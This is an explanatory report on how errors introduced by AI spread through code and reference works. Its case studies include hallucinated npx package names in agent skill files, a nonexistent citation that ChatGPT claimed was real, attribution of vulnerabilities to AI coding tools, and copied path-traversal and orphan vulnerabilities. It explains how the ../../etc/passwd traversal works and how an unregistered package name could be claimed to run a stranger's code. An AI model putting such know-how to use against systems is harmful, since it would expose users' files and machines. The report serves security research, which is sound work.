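# How errors introduced by AI spread through software and reference works

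## How software and reference works build on earlier work

Programmers build new programs largely from code that other people have published, and scholars and encyclopedia editors support claims by citing earlier publications. This saves a lot of work, but it also spreads mistakes. A flaw in popular code turns up in the programs that use it, and a misreported finding turns up in later articles. In software, *upstream* means the work that someone reuses and *downstream* means whatever reuses it. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, a growing share of code, documentation and reference lists has come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text using statistical patterns learned from huge collections of text. People and other AI systems then reuse this output.

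### Two chains

On 17 October 2025, 47 instruction files for AI agents appeared in wshobson/agents, a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. These files, called skills, explain how to carry out a task to a coding agent, an AI system that reads a project's code, edits files and runs commands. At least two of the files included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a tool that did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name from that upload to 237 other GitHub projects. On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered the name with an empty package and monitored its downloads. A newly registered name normally gets 60 to 100 automated downloads on its first day and then none, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following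 the instruction, which is a reasonable interpretation, though download counts do not identify who or what made the requests.

Scholars have repeatedly cited a paper that nobody wrote. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes handling a manuscript as a journal editor and finding a citation to "Education governance and datafication", an article credited to Williamson alone that Williamson had never written. A web search found the same title in a different journal, with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author, but that article did not exist either. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) investigated a nonexistent paper credited to the same pair. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, had created a record for it from authors' reference lists, showing 43 citations. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find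 the paper, it said the paper existed and offered as proof a web page from another journal that only cited it.

Nobody has established where this second chain began. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests human error. But Tay also notes that they come from very poor sources, so even the dates are doubtful.

### Why a package can be repaired and a copy cannot

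Developers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the full history of their changes. Each recorded change, called a commit, has a date, so Eriksen could determine when react-codeshift first appeared. Anyone can make a linked copy of a public repository, called a fork. Anyone can also propose a change to the original by sending a pull request, which the maintainers accept or reject.

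Programmers can share code by publishing it as a named, versioned package in a package registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A program that needs the package declares it as a dependency. Packages usually have dependencies of their own, which become transitive dependencies of the program, so a small program can depend on hundreds of packages its author never chose.

Suppose 1,000 programs depend on version 2.3.1 of a package, and this version contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The package's author corrects the flaw and publishes version 2.3.2. Programs commonly declare a range of acceptable versions ("2.3.1 or later, but below 3.0"), so a fresh installation can fetch the corrected version without any change to the program's own code, and one edit can repair all 1,000 programs. The repair may take a while to reach them, because many projects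 keep a lock file that holds every dependency at an exact version until somebody asks for an update, and software already in operation keeps its old code until someone rebuilds it. Each entry in a public catalogue, called a CVE, describes a known vulnerability and the product it affects. Scanning tools can check a project's declared dependencies against these entries and warn the developers.

Now suppose the 1,000 developers had pasted the faulty function into their own files instead. It would not appear in any dependency list, and a scanner that searches for the package's name would find no match. The original author could not know who had copied the function, and releasing version 2.3.2 would not change those copies.

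Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, studied a short, popular piece of web server code that lets a visitor read files outside the public folder. They ran attacks to confirm that 1,756 open-source projects contained an exploitable version. Variable names and coding styles differed between projects, so each one needed its own patch. The researchers sent full details to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw. The flaw also appeared in teaching examples. A version in Mozilla's developer documentation was fixed in 2022, but one on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow was still faulty when they wrote. Reid, Eng and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, make the general point that whole files can carry a vulnerability into new projects even after other versions of the same code have been fixed.

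### The routes of reuse

Dependencies and pasted code are two of seven routes by which an error can travel downstream.

| Route | What passes downstream | Does a link to the source survive? | Does an upstream correction arrive by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependency | A package's code, as published | Yes, as a name and version | Usually, at the next update within the accepted range |
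| Copied code | Lines, files or a whole repository | In forks; otherwise only if the copier leaves a note | No |
| Imitation by a coding agent | A pattern, rewritten for a new place | No | No |
| Instructions in documentation | A command, a setting or a package name | Seldom, once someone has copied the instruction | Only for readers who return to the corrected page |
| Citation | A pointer to a work, usually with a claim about it | Yes, provided the work exists | No |
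| Retrieval | Text that an AI system finds while composing an answer | Often, as a link in the answer | In later answers, once the search reaches the corrected page |
| Training data | Statistical patterns in a model | Rarely | No; the developer has to train or adjust the model again |

Forks fall between the first two rows of the table. GitHub records which repository a fork came from, and the fork's owner can easily bring in later corrections, but somebody has to do it. The most popular project in Akhoundali and colleagues' sample had more than 5,200 forks, most of which were probably vulnerable too.

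Imitated code is even harder to trace than pasted code. Before a coding agent adds a feature, it typically reads neighbouring files to learn how the project does things. If the existing code handles file names unsafely, the agent may write a new function with the same flaw but different names and a different layout, so a search for identical text will miss it.

A line of documentation can be a command that someone will run. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recounts following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, in July 2025. They called for npx, a program that fetches a package from the npm registry and runs it immediately, followed by the name mikro-orm-esm. The registry had no package of that name. Because the instruction identified the package only by its name, it would have fetched and run a stranger's code if a stranger had registered that name.

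A citation gives a reference (author, title, journal, year) and usually supports a claim. Readers can see which source was used, but a published article does not change when one of its sources is corrected. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, cites a 2021 study of biomedical papers in which only about 5% of the citations made after a retraction acknowledged it. Tay points out on the library site of Singapore Management University that a researcher may also rely on a respectable-looking paper whose own references later prove to be fabricated. If a reference does not exist, there is no work to retract. Looking it up may not help either, because a few citations are enough to make a missing article findable in a scholarly search engine, as Han, Manoharan and colleagues explain in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*.

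Retrieval is an AI system's search for documents to use while it composes an answer, and Tay's exchange with ChatGPT is an example of it going wrong. The chatbot supplied a link, and anyone who followed it could have seen that the page only cited the paper. If the journal corrected that page, a later search might give a better answer, but any answer already pasted into a manuscript would stay the same.

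Researchers know least about how errors spread through training data. A model learns from billions of passages, usually with no record of which ones shaped a given sentence, so correcting a web page does not change models that are already trained. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, expect false references in open-access papers to reappear through later models, because developers train on those papers. Tay doubts that human citation mistakes teach models particular false references, since each mistake is a tiny fraction of the training text. Neither offers a direct test. Tay's doubt seems stronger for a single odd reference than for code repeated across thousands of projects.

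### Three kinds of error

The name react-codeshift is almost certainly an error introduced by AI, meaning one that first appeared in a model's output, but the evidence is indirect. Eriksen describes the 47 files as LLM-generated, and Aikido, the security company that published Eriksen's findings, wrote in a later article that "we can guess" someone asked an AI to write them. No record of the model's output has been found.

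AI can repeat errors that people made before the model existed. The oldest copy of the faulty web-server code that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010. Commenters had warned about the flaw as early as 2012, but others insisted that the code was safe. When the researchers asked several chatbots to write a similar server, 76 of 80 attempts contained the flaw. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still did. The chatbots included GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current models. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the pattern from public code. This is the most likely explanation, but the experiment did not trace any answer to a source, and the flawed version is also close to the simplest possible server.

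The same error can also arise independently in several places, which is easy to mistake for copying. *GhostCite* (2026) describes how this can happen with references. A model combines author names, venues and technical terms that often occur together in a field into a citation that looks right. Two people who ask similar models similar questions may therefore receive the same nonexistent paper without either having seen the other's work. An editors' summary in Digital Humanities Now, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, reports the view that the Williamson and Piattoeva reference is such a case, a predictable combination of real names, journals and keywords. Williamson found variants with one title and two sets of authors and journals, which fit that account at least as well as they fit careless copying.

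Deleting every copy of a faulty pasted function fixes the problem, but a false reference that AI models generate independently may reappear even after every copy is deleted.

### What counts as evidence of spread

To show that an error has spread, an investigator needs to identify its origin, find copies of it and show a link between the origin and the copies. Counting how often the error occurs only finds the copies.

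One human error from before ChatGPT can be traced from its origin to its copies. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes a made-up reference that the publisher Elsevier had used to illustrate its preferred format, and that was later cited nearly 400 times. The explanation offered is sloppy writing, sloppy checking and possibly a software bug, which suggests that many authors left the sample in their manuscripts. If so, the error passed from one template to hundreds of papers, and those papers need not have copied it from each other.

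The react-codeshift case meets the standard better than most. The commit history shows the error's earliest known appearance, and about 100 forks kept the instruction file in its original location. But a fork copies everything in a repository, so 100 forks are weak evidence that 100 people chose this instruction. The edited copies are stronger evidence. The false name survived when one user put the file into more than 30 repositories, when somebody translated it into Japanese, and when somebody else replaced npx with a rival program, bunx. With links of this quality, one can begin to estimate an onward rate, the average number of new faulty copies that one faulty item produces downstream.

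The evidence for the scholarly chain is patchier. ChatGPT's answer pointed to the page it relied on, which demonstrates one link, but the origins of the 43 citations are less clear. Tay thinks they probably come from a mix of people who found the Google Scholar record, people who copied a reference list, AI systems that found a citing page, and AI systems that independently generated a variant, which Google Scholar's matching then grouped with the rest.

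Large surveys run into the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They used the share that they could not match to any real work before LLMs came into wide use as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to AI. This gives an estimate for the literature as a whole, but cannot settle whether AI invented any particular reference. They also followed 2,241 preprints (papers posted before peer review) that contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the false references remained in the journal version. This shows that errors persist between versions of the same paper, but not that they spread, which would require someone else to copy the reference from that paper into their own.

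Their method would also miss a false reference that had been copied often enough. As a last check, they looked up each unmatched title in Google Scholar and accepted it as real if several papers had consistently cited it.

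## Security flaws traced to AI-written code

The origin of an error is easiest to trace in software, because a repository records the date and named author of every commit. However, it does not reliably record whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. Some researchers therefore search the commit record for marks that AI tools leave, and others try to recognise AI-written code from the code itself.

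### How the Vibe Security Radar attributes a flaw

*Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), is a public list, starting from May 2025, of known vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. The name refers to vibe coding, the practice of telling an AI system what a program should do and using the resulting code without reading it closely.

One of the listed flaws is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can instruct through chat services. On the workplace chat service Feishu, it was supposed to accept instructions only from users on an approved list. But it compared the list with the sender's display name, which users can change, as well as their fixed ID. An attacker could therefore get past the check by using an approved ID as their display name.

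To attribute a flaw like this, the radar collects advisories (published warnings about vulnerabilities) from several public databases, including the CVE catalogue, and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. Many advisories link to that commit. If one doesn't, the radar searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.

The fix shows which lines were wrong, and a standard command, git blame, shows which commit last changed each of them. This method, known as SZZ, works well when the fix replaces a bad line, as a correction to OpenClaw's comparison would. It works less well when the original mistake was an omission, because the fix then only adds lines and there is no faulty line to look up. This weakness matters here, since Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, mentions agents that build features with no authentication at all.

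Vibe Security Radar then checks the suspect commit for an AI tool's signature. This can be a line naming the tool as co-author, the tool's email address, or a standard phrase in the commit message. The radar lists 40 tools it can recognise, and it ignores ordinary automation accounts such as Dependabot, which updates dependencies.

A signed commit may have changed the same file for an unrelated reason, so a language model makes the final check. It first reads the fix and describes the vulnerability, its root cause and the relevant files. It then reads each signed commit and judges whether that commit introduced the flaw. The lab says it uses a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and warns that this model may misjudge borderline cases, but recent entries on the list show GPT-5.4 as the model used. The lab gives no error rate for either model.

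### Why the count is a minimum and not a rate

The radar's published count up to 24 March 2026 shows 78 AI-linked cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity, among 46,831 advisories. The radar can trace a flaw only if it has the fix, which it had for only about 11,200 of the advisories (24%).

Even where there is a fix, the radar misses AI code that carries no signature. Hanqing Zhao explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the suggestions GitHub Copilot offers while a programmer types leave no trace, whereas Anthropic's agent Claude Code always adds a signature. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March 2026 and Copilot for four, but these counts are very weak evidence of whether Claude Code writes less secure code than Copilot.

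Authors also remove AI signatures from their code. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely vibe-coded, but the radar could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Based on projects like this, Hanqing Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. This is an informed guess because nobody knows how typical OpenClaw is, and it excludes flaws that never received a public identifier.

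The count may also include flaws that AI did not cause. A signature covers a whole commit, including any lines that a person rewrote before saving it, and the model used to judge causation can be wrong. So the count is a lower bound only if such false positives are rare, which seems likely, though the lab has not shown it.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but this is not a reliable estimate of AI's share of vulnerabilities. Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub at the time, so the estimate would imply that AI code is over 20 times safer than other code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao calls such a conclusion not credible and attributes the low number to "detection blind spots". Even if every AI tool's commits were labeled, the two percentages would not be comparable, because an advisory published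 in 2026 may concern code from 2012, while the 4% describes new commits, many of which go into personal projects where nobody looks for vulnerabilities.

*Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 article from Georgia Tech, reports that the radar found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, with 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. But use of AI coding agents was also growing fast. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that in projects with at least one AI-signed commit, the AI share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. This growth could explain much of the increase in cases, even if the quality of the code did not change.

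### What signatures miss

Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories, using data up to late 2025, and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for the tool's own account as the author, a common method in earlier studies, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the rest named Claude in the commit message.

Other agents hardly appear in commits. A separate census of pull requests had found 814,522 from OpenAI's agent Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute the gap to squash merging, in which a maintainer combines a pull request's commits into one new commit and the agent's name disappears. The coding tool Cursor had 32,941 pull requests and no recognisable commits. Anyone who relied on commit signatures would mistake a flaw from one of those pull requests for a person's work.

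Some projects contain a file of instructions for an agent, which is even weaker evidence. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that such a file shows that the project is ready for agents or has adopted them, but not that an agent wrote the lines that matter for security.

Before AI agents signed commits, the main clue that AI had written code was a programmer's comment saying so. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". From 82,413 results, they removed duplicates and files that were not programs, leaving 7,703 files with such a phrase in a comment. They treated everything from that comment onwards as AI-written. More than nine in ten of the files were credited to ChatGPT.

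Schreiber and Tippe then ran CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of weakness without running it. It reported 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types, but none in 87.9% of the AI-generated code. Python files had problems more often (16% to 18.5%, depending on the AI tool) than JavaScript files (about 9%) or TypeScript files (2.5% to 7%). They had no human-written files to compare these with, so the figures do not show whether the AI made the code less secure. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also be unusual, perhaps more careful or less experienced than average, and the models are now several generations old.

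Georgia Tech's lab plans to train models to recognise AI code that has no signature from the way it names variables, structures functions and handles errors, but this may be difficult. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared commits by five agents with human commits from the same repositories, after removing the signatures, and found that the two groups differed mainly in the length of the commit message. Developers can edit the message as easily as they can remove a signature, and it doesn't help identify code that someone has pasted elsewhere.

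### Identifying AI code without signatures

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a detector to label code as human or AI from the code alone. They examined changes to GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories from 2022 to mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They report that people introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities. AI-introduced flaws were about as severe as human ones (a median of 7.0 against 7.1 on the standard ten-point scale), but attackers could reach a slightly larger share of them over a network (86.8% against 80.8%).

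Three of the paper's claims bear directly on how errors spread. The first is that near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects because their developers use the same models. The other two are that, where review is shallow, AI-introduced defects last longer and spread to more files and repositories. All three claims appear in the abstract, but the body gives no figures for how many templates matched, how long defects survived or how many repositories they affected. The nearest evidence is that some types of weakness were especially common in code labelled as AI. For example, the detector attributed to AI 50.7% of the cases in one category, to do with badly escaped output. Such a concentration would be expected if models repeat the same mistakes, but it does not show that the code was nearly identical.

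The larger problem is the detector, which Wang and colleagues built by combining five existing programs designed to detect AI-written prose. If the most precise program gave a very high confidence that a file was AI-written, they used that result. Otherwise they took a weighted average of all five. They collected about 40,000 human files and 40,000 AI files and tested the detector on 70% of them. It was right 71.8% of the time, with a precision of 0.716 (the share of files labelled AI that really were) and a recall of 0.722 (the share of AI files it caught). With equal numbers of human and AI files, these figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of the human files as AI.

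An error rate this high can swamp the result. If a share *s* of the files in some collection is really AI-written, the detector should label as AI a share of about

0.72 × *s* + 0.29 × (1 − *s*)

At the error rates measured on the test files, the detector would report 29% AI-written code even if there were none. Wang and colleagues report lower figures than that for vulnerabilities introduced by AI (below 25%), all Java files (25.4%) and all C files (27.3%). The most likely explanation is that the detector's error rates are different on real repositories. If so, those rates are unknown, and nobody can correct the 75% figure for them.

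There is good reason to expect such a difference, because all the human code in the test files dates from 2008 to 2010, which guarantees that no language model wrote it, while the AI code is recent. Programming style, libraries and the languages themselves changed a lot in between. The five detectors were not trained on these files, but Wang and colleagues used some of them to decide which detectors to keep and which to trust most. A detector that responded to modern style would have scored well on this test and then labelled modern human code as AI. Consistent with this, TypeScript has the highest reported AI share in real repositories, at 45.4%, and the human test files cannot include any because Microsoft did not release the language until 2012.

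The detector also puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, though ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Testing it on human-written code from 2019 or 2020 would help separate the effect of the code's age from that of its authorship. Until somebody does this, the study is weak evidence about whether AI or humans introduced particular vulnerabilities.

The paper also contradicts itself on whether AI makes software safer overall. It reports that AI accounted for a larger share of vulnerabilities introduced than of vulnerabilities fixed in every language studied, but later reports that in 2022 AI's share of fixes was three to five percentage points higher than its share of introductions.

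### How long the flaws last

Better figures on persistence come from signed commits. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 of them from more than 6,000 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each. They scanned every changed file before and after the commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same problem in the latest version of the repository.

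The study found 484,366 problems, and 22.7% of those it could track were still in the code. But 89.3% of the problems were code smells, meaning untidy code that is hard to maintain, so the 22.7% is not a survival rate for vulnerabilities. It also combines commits of different ages, and there has been little time to fix the most recent problems.

Two of their examples were later fixed. In a project called hysteria2, Copilot wrote a system command in a form that could let an attacker add commands of their own. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, fixed this. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which made the program fail. A maintainer fixed the error three weeks later.

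Liu and colleagues followed only AI commits, so their figures do not show whether human mistakes in the same projects would have lasted longer. They also measured how long errors survived within a repository, not whether they were copied into others. The radar can show where a vulnerability began, but it also does not count the programs that inherited it. One of its early cases was in the x402 SDK, a toolkit for other developers to build on, where a single flaw could reach many programs.

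Hanqing Zhao expects the same bugs to appear across projects because millions of developers use the same models. If so, an attacker who finds a pattern once can search for it in thousands of repositories. This is plausible, and Akhoundali and colleagues' tests, in which chatbots kept reproducing the old web-server flaw, illustrate the mechanism. But this differs from one project copying another, and neither the radar nor Wang and colleagues have measured how common it is.

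### Is AI-written code less secure than human code?

Comparing the security of AI-written and human-written code requires samples of each that were written for similar purposes and checked in the same way. Few studies meet both conditions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security benchmarks usually test AI code without a matched human version, and that studies of real repositories seldom compare code that does the same job. Experiments with volunteers have also been inconclusive. Schreiber and Tippe cite one in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and another in which they did better.

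The clearest evidence from 2026 that AI code is worse comes from *SWE-chat*, a study of real people's sessions with coding agents. The researchers ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted new security findings per 1,000 lines.

| How the code was written | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Vibe coding | 0.47 |
| Person and agent together | 0.15 |
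| Person alone | 0.12 |

The scanner flagged security flaws in vibe-coded commits at nearly four times the rate for human-written ones. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of projects involved, since people probably vibe-code more web applications and quick prototypes, where such flaws are common. Scanner findings also include false alarms. Still, the same scanner checked all three groups, which isn't the case in most studies.

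Tests of models on set tasks also give poor results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave agents 186 requests for security-sensitive features in real projects, without any security guidance. Of the solutions that worked, 79.3% were insecure. The agent they highlight used Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Veracode, a company that sells code security tools, regularly tests newer models. In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reported that the pass rate across more than 100 models had barely moved in a year. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead. These results show that AI systems often write insecure code when nobody asks for security, but not how often programmers with the same brief would do so.

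Khosravani and Mockus offer the best evidence that AI commits cause fewer bugs than other commits. They looked at files in which a person later fixed a bug and checked who had made the change just before the fix. If AI commits caused bugs as often as other commits, AI's share of those changes would be about the same as its share of all commits. Claude Code made them at 0.33 times the expected rate, the agent OpenHands at 0.38 times and Aider, another coding tool, at 0.56 times. The previous change is only a rough guide to a bug's cause, but in a check of 357 cases, its results matched those of the more exact SZZ method 99% of the time on whether a human or AI had caused the bug. Developers also undid Claude Code's commits less often than human ones (1.1% against 1.6%), though they undid those of OpenHands more often.

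There are reasons to discount these ratios. They cover bugs of every kind, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years in code that works well. The method counts unsigned AI commits as human and considers only fixes made by people. More than half of Claude Code's commits appear to be bug fixes, so an agent may have repaired many AI mistakes before a person got to them. The results are evidence against the view that AI commits are generally careless, but they are much less informative about vulnerabilities.

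*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared likely AI code with matched human code. It found that the two were similar in structure and that the differences in security depended on the programming language. Commits involving AI were smaller but needed more changes afterwards.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the security of AI code depends on how it was written. In *SWE-chat*, code that a person and an agent wrote together had only slightly more security flaws than code that a person wrote alone. Only code that people left to the agent had many more. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that shallow review is the problem, and the measurements in *SWE-chat* are more reliable than theirs.

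The Register cites an estimate that Claude Code added 30.7 billion lines to public repositories in 90 days. At the rate *SWE-chat* reports for human-written code, this code would contain about 3.7 million security findings. At the rate it reports for vibe coding, there would be about 14 million. Most would be minor or in projects that nobody uses, but other programmers and their agents could still copy the code.

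## Flawed code copied by people and imitated by AI agents

A flaw in a public repository can reach other projects when a person copies the file or a coding agent reads it and writes something similar, even if no package includes the flawed code. Most of the evidence on copying concerns errors that people made before AI tools were common, but it shows what happens to a flawed file once other projects have their own copies. The evidence on imitation by agents is newer and comes mainly from one experiment.

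### A web server that gives away files

Akhoundali and colleagues tracked a flaw in a JavaScript program of about a dozen lines that turns a folder into a website. When a visitor asks for photo.jpg, the program adds that name to the address of the public folder and sends back the file it finds there. In a file address, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for ../../etc/passwd can download a list of the computer's user accounts from outside the public folder. Security researchers call this path traversal. Attackers can also use it to read a running program's settings, which often include passwords. In 484 cases, Akhoundali and colleagues could also crash the server by requesting an endless file that the program tried to load into memory.

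Programmers disagreed about this code for years, probably because the obvious test makes it look safe. Web browsers remove the dots when they tidy up an address before sending it, so the attack fails in a browser. The command-line tool curl does the same unless the user adds a special option. Attackers can still send the dots. Commenters insisted that the oldest known copy, from 2010, was safe, and one of them had tested it first.

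The code also reached places where people learn to program. The copies in Mozilla's documentation and on Stack Overflow both date from 2015, and the Stack Overflow page has had more than 758,000 views. Several courses on Node.js, the system that runs such programs, also taught the flawed code. The number of flawed projects, dated by when the code entered them, grew until 2017 and again from 2019. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest that a popular free course from 2019 may explain the second rise, but say this needs more evidence. The dates are consistent with the code spreading from teaching material into projects, but they do not show where any particular project got its copy. Some people may also have written the program independently, since it is short.

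To find the affected projects, the researchers built an automated pipeline. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the pipeline kept adding words to the query to split large result sets. The scanner Semgrep then discarded the files that looked safe. The pipeline started each remaining program in an isolated environment, put a file of random text outside the public folder and tried to download it. A program counted as exploitable only if it sent back that text.

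| Stage | Files remaining |
|---|---|
| Search terms matched | 41,870 |
| Semgrep reported the flaw | 8,397 |
| The program started automatically | 4,489 |
| The attack succeeded | 1,756 |

A real attack confirmed every counted case, so the 1,756 should include very few false alarms. But the pipeline missed some vulnerable projects. The researchers manually ran the 30 most popular projects it had failed to start and found that nine of them were vulnerable.

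The researchers wrote privately to 31 very popular projects, and 13 fixed the flaw. They sent public pull requests, with patches written by GPT-4, to 433 others, and 50 fixed it. The popular projects' higher repair rate may be due to more active maintainers rather than the private approach. In total, 63 of the 464 reports (14%) led to fixes. The researchers did not notify most of the unpopular or unmaintained projects, so the known fixes cover less than 4% of the exploitable projects they found.

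Of the maintainers who did not accept the patch, two said they used the server only during development, and two thought the report was spam. Another, who maintained a web development course at a leading US university, preferred to write a different fix and include it in the next version of the course material. That fix may matter more than most because students copy code from courses.

In Akhoundali and colleagues' chatbot test, described earlier, 76 of the 80 file servers written by eight chatbots of that time had the flaw. When the researchers asked for a secure server at the start, 56 of 80 had it. When they asked the chatbots to secure the code they had just written, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable. GPT-3.5 never produced a secure version under any of these conditions.

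A chatbot can make the same kind of mistake as people without repeating a particular person's code. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared 108 pieces of Java code from Stack Overflow with GPT-3.5's answers to the same security questions. The scanner CodeQL reported 302 weaknesses in the human code and 248 in the chatbot's. Weak cryptography was the most common problem in both. But when the researchers counted each distinct weakness once per piece of code, only 25% appeared in both the human answer and the chatbot's answer to the same question. This suggests that flawed AI code is often not a copy of the most similar flawed human code, though GPT-3.5 may have learned the other mistakes from different pages.

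### Orphan vulnerabilities

Researchers can trace exact copies much more reliably than similar code. World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public repositories, stores a fingerprint of every version of every file. Files with the same fingerprint have the same contents, so a researcher can look up a flawed file and find every project that has ever contained an identical copy.

Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, used the archive to measure copying across almost 108 million projects containing about 16 billion file versions. They counted ordinary forks as part of the original project and treated the project with the earliest commit as a file's origin. At least half of the reused files came from small or medium-sized projects, so a security team that checks only popular projects would miss many places where a copied flaw can start. The study also surveyed 374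 developers who had written or reused such files. These developers were generally not concerned about bugs in the code they reused, though they were willing to use a package manager for it if one was available.

These counts are minimums. If someone edits a file before first committing it, its fingerprint changes and the archive shows no copy. The archive also misses a single function pasted into a larger file, which is probably how many people copy code from Stack Overflow.

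Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, studied what happens to copied code when the original gets a security fix. They call a vulnerability an orphan if it remains in copied code after someone has fixed it in another project. They tracked four known flaws, including two in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, and one in libpng, which reads PNG images. The counts below include forks, unlike those in the 2024 study.

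| Flaw and year of original fix | Projects with a vulnerable version | Projects with a fixed version | File changed, result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |
| OpenSSL "Heartbleed", 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| libpng, 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |

The 2021 OpenSSL fix was recent when the researchers checked, so many maintainers had had little time to act. Projects had had seven years to deal with Heartbleed, a famous flaw that exposed private data. Of the 121 projects that still contained it, 113 had shown no activity since before the fix. The libpng flaw was officially rated critical but was far less famous, and tens of thousands of copies remained more than three years later.

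The libpng row makes the problem look worse than it is, because the unknown column includes projects that had edited the file themselves, even if their edits fixed the flaw. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus inspected ten such projects and found that eight had fixed it. If those ten were typical, about 16,000 more projects had fixed the flaw. Another 28,376 had deleted the file. About 60% of the projects that had ever contained the flaw would still have it, although ten projects are a very small sample. The researchers also assumed that every older version of the file was vulnerable, but some may date from before the mistake.

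They then chose 82 independent projects with recent activity, confirmed by hand that each contained the libpng flaw, and sent the maintainers a patch. Seven accepted it and one updated to a newer version of libpng. Two decided to keep the vulnerable code, and the other 72 did not reply within two weeks. GitHub's Dependabot, which checks only declared dependencies, had not reported the flaw in any of the projects hosted on GitHub.

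Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*. They started from 3,615 vulnerable files that the original projects had since fixed. Other projects had copied 3,014 of these files, producing 3,044,644 copies in 719,131 projects. Of the copied files, 305 had been copied only once and 380 had more than a thousand copies each. In 95.4% of cases the copy was in the same folder structure as the original, which suggests that people usually copy a whole library and not just the file they need.

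Projects later replaced only 100,889 of the copies, or 3.3%, with a fixed version from the original project. (The paper's abstract gives 1.3%, which does not match the paper's own counts.) Another 2.3% changed in some other way, and 94.4% did not change. Half of the fixes took less than 80 days, but the average was 459 days because some took years. Popular projects were slower, though the researchers had expected them to be quicker. In projects with at least 100 stars, half of the fixes took more than three years.

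The 3.3% figure overstates the practical danger. Of these projects, 71% had a single contributor, 61% had ten commits or fewer, and more than 80% had no stars. Many are probably coursework, experiments or backups that nobody runs. A vulnerable file can also be harmless in the project that copied it. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025), a study of unpatched forks, describes a version of the Linux kernel for ARM devices. Its maintainer pointed out that flaws specific to x86 processors do not affect it, even though the flawed code is still in the repository.

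People can still copy code from an abandoned project, though, and an AI system can read it as easily as an active one. The original project's warning will not appear beside the copied code.

The more recent *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) reports much higher repair rates. It examined 17,314 commits that copied files later linked to a known vulnerability. In 88% of them, a developer had put a dependency's source code directly into a project, a practice called vendoring. Projects had adopted the original's fix in 44% of the vendored cases, compared with 71% of cases where the copy was a fork or developers were keeping it in sync with the original. If every later edit to the file counts as a repair, the rates rise to 83% and 86%, so the true rates lie somewhere between the two sets of figures.

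The gap between 44% and 3.3% is too large to explain by progress between 2023 and 2026. One study counts commits and the other counts individual files, and the older one includes a huge number of dormant projects. Repairs were slow in both. In the newer study, the median delay between the original fix and the edit that removed the flaw from the copy was 640 days, among cases where both could be dated.

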